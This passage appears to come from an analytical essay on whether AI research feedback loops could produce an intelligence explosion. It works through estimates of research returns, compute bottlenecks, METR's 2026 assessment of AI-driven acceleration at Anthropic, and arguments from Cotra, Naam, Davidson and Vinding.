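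As a technology nears its ceiling, *r* must fall towards zero, because no amount of research can push the technology past that ceiling. Nobody knows how soon this would happen with AI. Forethought argues that the limits are probably well above human level, since people were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science and are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible. This is a reasonable argument against a ceiling exactly at human level, but we can't infer from it whether there is room for five more doublings or fifty.

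For the same reason, a measurement of *r* applies only to the range it covers. Ord emphasises that returns above 1 over a limited period can't prove that growth will continue to a singularity, and returns below 1 can't rule one out. He still counts such measurements as evidence, especially if they show whether returns are rising or falling.

The simplest equations and Tadepalli's model also leave out the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models. Suppose research effort equals the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of experiments. If the number of experiments can't grow, doubling the researchers raises effort by only 41%, and *r* must exceed 2 for growth to explode. If more efficient software also doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run, the threshold returns to 1. This works only if small experiments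 can replace those as large as the newest models.

Past estimates of *r* may also overstate researchers' contribution. Forethought notes that AI software improved while computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress may have come from running more and larger experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, the same researchers might have achieved much less. But if the supply keeps growing, AI will improve faster than the fixed-compute equations imply.

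Manufacturing time is another obstacle for hardware. An *r* of 5 would be high enough for explosive improvement in chips if AI did the research, but new chips have to be made before anyone can use them. Building factories and perfecting new manufacturing methods takes years, so even a strong feedback loop in hardware may have a long minimum generation time.

### How fast growth can be without a singularity

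These obstacles make a true singularity very unlikely, but a fast takeoff doesn't require one, or even an *r* above 1. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and AI software first doubles a month after AI has fully automated the research. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet after about 300 days the software is 32 times as good as it was at the start. A gain this fast depends mostly on how quickly AI is improving when the loop begins, which *r* doesn't measure.

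Ord similarly argues that a constant speed-up would compress the growth curve in time without changing its shape. If AI made research ten times as fast and the acceleration then stopped, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 10,000-fold increase would take less than five months instead of four years.

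## How strong the feedback loop in AI research is

If AI did all the research on AI software with a fixed supply of chips, progress would speed up only if *r*, the returns to research, were above 1. Nobody has observed that situation yet, so the evidence comes from estimates of *r* for years when people did the research, and from a 2026 assessment of how much AI is helping one leading company.

This evidence best supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research. It gives weaker support to the claim that the speed-up is growing, and the weakest to the most ambitious claim, that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips.

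### Estimates of *r* for AI software

In a 2025 study for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated *r* for AI software from figures they collected on the growth of software and research effort. They mostly measured software improvement by efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a program needs to reach the same performance.

The most relevant detailed estimate comes from image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, which implies that effort doubled roughly every 13 months. The table gives the central estimates that Forethought reports.

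| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but not by much compared with their uncertainty. Epoch's range for image recognition, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4. The highest estimate is also the least reliable. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but most programmers don't work on improving algorithms.

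Forethought's best guess for *r* in AI software is about 1 to 4, higher than the image recognition figure, because efficiency figures leave out some kinds of progress. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by giving them better tools, and these gains multiply the gains from more efficient training. Forethought thinks this could as much as double *r*. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, could plausibly double it again. Both adjustments seem to go in the right direction, but they are guesses, and without them the evidence that *r* is above 1 would be much weaker.

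### With a fixed supply of chips

Researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing quickly. To allow for this, Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the supply of chips stops growing. The new range includes very different futures. Suppose software first doubles one month after AI takes over the research:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Improvement after a year |
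|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 13-fold |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 4,096-fold |
| 2 | Takes about 30% less time | Infinite after 3.4 months |

Where *r* falls in this range depends largely on whether progress needs large experiments. Forethought gives several reasons why small ones might be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, require little computing power.

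On the other hand, some past progress may have come from trying new ideas at scales that nobody could afford before. Each increase in computing power would then have made more easy discoveries possible. With a fixed number of chips, these would run out, and *r* could fall faster than the historical data suggest. Forethought considers the question open.

The main training run for a leading model has typically lasted months, so the generation time is long. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Companies choose how long to train by weighing the cost of chips against the value of finishing early. If progress were very fast, a model that took months to train would be out of date when it was finished. Companies would then have a strong reason to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or to use shorter runs, although training times can't shrink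 forever.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

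Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's main findings on Anthropic's rate of progress. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

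METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted.

On these figures, AI by itself raised the rate of progress by about 60%, which is less than a doubling. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate would have reached about 1.2 without AI. The rise from 1.2 to 1.9 is still a very large effect for a tool that, according to the staff METR interviewed, mainly assisted people and rarely made fully autonomous contributions.

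### Reasons for caution

Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the report's most important number. METR's own team also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

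The index covers only some kinds of work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress could be slower on messier tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run next, which is an important part of research.

The result also depends on what METR compared recent progress with. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations include that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also considered whether Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration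 would be a return to a normal pace.

Epoch's public index has risen steadily since 2024, with no similar doubling in the past year. The two indexes use different tests. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's gives more weight to programming and multi-step tasks, while progress in mathematics affects Epoch's more. He thinks programming matters more for starting a feedback loop. METR also had scores for three unreleased models that were better than any public model. Zvi notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

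Anthropic's figures were slightly lower than METR's but moved in the same direction. In September 2026 the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to the inclusion of newer, unreleased models.

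The company had been more cautious in August. Its public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

A factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised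 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

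1. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on the quality of its software. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so software must have improved more than twice as fast as before. She estimates 2 to 3 times.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments are equally important, research effort equals the square root of labour times experiments. With no extra experiments, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
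3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Genewein and colleagues' estimates of growth in effective compute support the first step. Better algorithms supply about 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Progress in algorithms would therefore have to become about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate if hardware kept improving at its current pace.

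Cotra notes that a tenfold increase is close to what Anthropic's staff report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But these answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and Infobae reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

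Other measures give much lower figures. Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from standard economic models that coding tools alone had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

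In a controlled trial, METR (2026) compared how long open-source programmers took with and without AI. Among newly recruited programmers, the difference was only 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. But the trial probably missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, and it began in August 2025, when models were much weaker, so it is poor evidence about Anthropic in October 2026. It is better evidence that programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be badly wrong, which METR had found in an earlier study.

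The index may also need less than a tenfold increase in labour to rise twice as fast. Cotra's calculation assumes that each step up the index still requires the same increase in effective compute as before. If reinforcement learning has made it easier to raise test scores, a smaller increase in research could be enough, and we could infer less from the faster rise about how much AI is helping.

### Is the speed-up still growing?

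METR's main figure compares one average rate before October 2025 with another afterwards, so it can't distinguish a single step from continuing acceleration.

The signs of continuing acceleration are weaker. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as one would expect if progress had sped up further, but this change is small compared with the uncertainty. Staff also reported twice the productivity gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that were accurate, the square-root rule in Cotra's argument would imply a further 41% increase in research effort within months. In its list of the report's limitations, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR mentions evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again.

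METR found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously limit progress over the next twelve months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the details.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument depends on AI taking over the parts of research that people still do, and the data from inside companies are less dramatic on this point. In a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Naam describes OpenAI's published figures on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. If successes were independent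 and a model could not recover from a failure, it would have a 22% chance of completing ten such tasks in a row.

Anthropic's figures, which Naam also discusses, show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research and development tasks but completing none autonomously. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

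### Could the loop sustain itself?

Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He wrote this before METR published its assessment. To see how the two compare, suppose that each doubling of AI's level multiplies research effort by 2ˢ, on top of the growth in effort that comes from outside. Under Jones's equation, progress then settles at:

growth rate of AI = *r* × growth rate of outside effort / (1 − *G*), where *G* = *r* × *s*

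*G* measures the strength of the loop. If *G* is 0, AI contributes nothing to its own improvement. If *G* is 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without feedback, but it fades if outside effort stops growing. If *G* is 1 or more, progress continues even without that growth.

If Naam's "strength" means the same as *G*, he estimates *G* at between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would speed up progress by only 11% to 25% in the long run. METR's figures can be roughly compared with his because, once the rate of progress settles, *G* equals the share of current progress due to AI. The table applies METR's guess of 80% to its central estimate and to the two ends of its range.

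| Progress compared with the earlier rate | Without AI's help | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 0.18 |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 0.38 |
| 3 times | 1.40 times | 0.53 |

The low end fits Naam's estimate. With the central figure, the loop is about twice as strong as it is at the top of his range, but it would still have to be 2.6 times stronger to sustain itself.

This calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new rate, which may be false. AI's usefulness to researchers rose very quickly in 2026, and a rapid increase in help can speed up progress for a while even if the loop is weak. But if the speed-up is still growing, the loop could be much stronger than the table suggests. *G* also rises as AI becomes able to do more kinds of research, and falls as the remaining improvements become harder to find. So METR's findings make Naam's estimate look somewhat too low for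 Anthropic, but they don't show that the loop is self-sustaining.

Davidson reached a similar conclusion a week after METR's report appeared. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. METR's findings made him expect automation much sooner but only moderately raised his confidence in an explosion, because the loop has three links and the evidence on each is different.

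Davidson now thinks the first link, from better AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he had believed. A moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large increase in useful work. The last link, from more research effort to better AI, also looks slightly stronger, since reinforcement learning made some recent progress easier. He is least sure about the middle link, where extra labour has to produce more research without extra computing power for experiments.

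METR's findings do count against one strong version of the compute bottleneck, in which progress can't speed up unless labour and computing power both grow faster. Only labour did, and progress sped up anyway. But a bottleneck could still appear later. The next table compares two rules for research effort with a fixed number of experiments. One is the square-root rule. Under the other, effort can never more than double, however much labour AI provides:

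effort = 2 / (1 / labour + 1 / experiments)

| Labour | Square-root rule | Rule with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.0 |

With four times as much labour, the two rules give similar results, and METR's range is almost too wide to distinguish them. With a hundred times as much labour, one rule gives five times as much research as the other. AI could therefore double a company's rate of progress, after which further increases in labour could add almost nothing.

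However, the number of experiments at Anthropic may not have been fixed, because its computing power was still growing. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, so we can't tell from Anthropic's record what would happen if its computing power stopped growing. To test this, a company would have to hold its computing power constant for several months and measure whether its software kept improving at the same rate. No company has reported such a test, so the best available estimate for fixed computing power is still Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2.

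The philosopher Magnus Vinding objects more generally that growth depends on many inputs and many kinds of ability spread across the whole economy, so even an enormous improvement in one leaves the others as limits. If AI did nine tenths of the necessary work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the process would be only ten times as fast. This is a strong objection to the idea that a single AI system could quickly outgrow the economy that supplies its chips and electricity. It is weaker against a software explosion, which requires fewer inputs and could use the chips that companies already have. Even there, one slow input would be enough to stop the acceleration, most likely computing power for experiments.

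A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still matter a great deal. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress 2 to 3 times as fast even without further acceleration, and he does not think the world could handle that.
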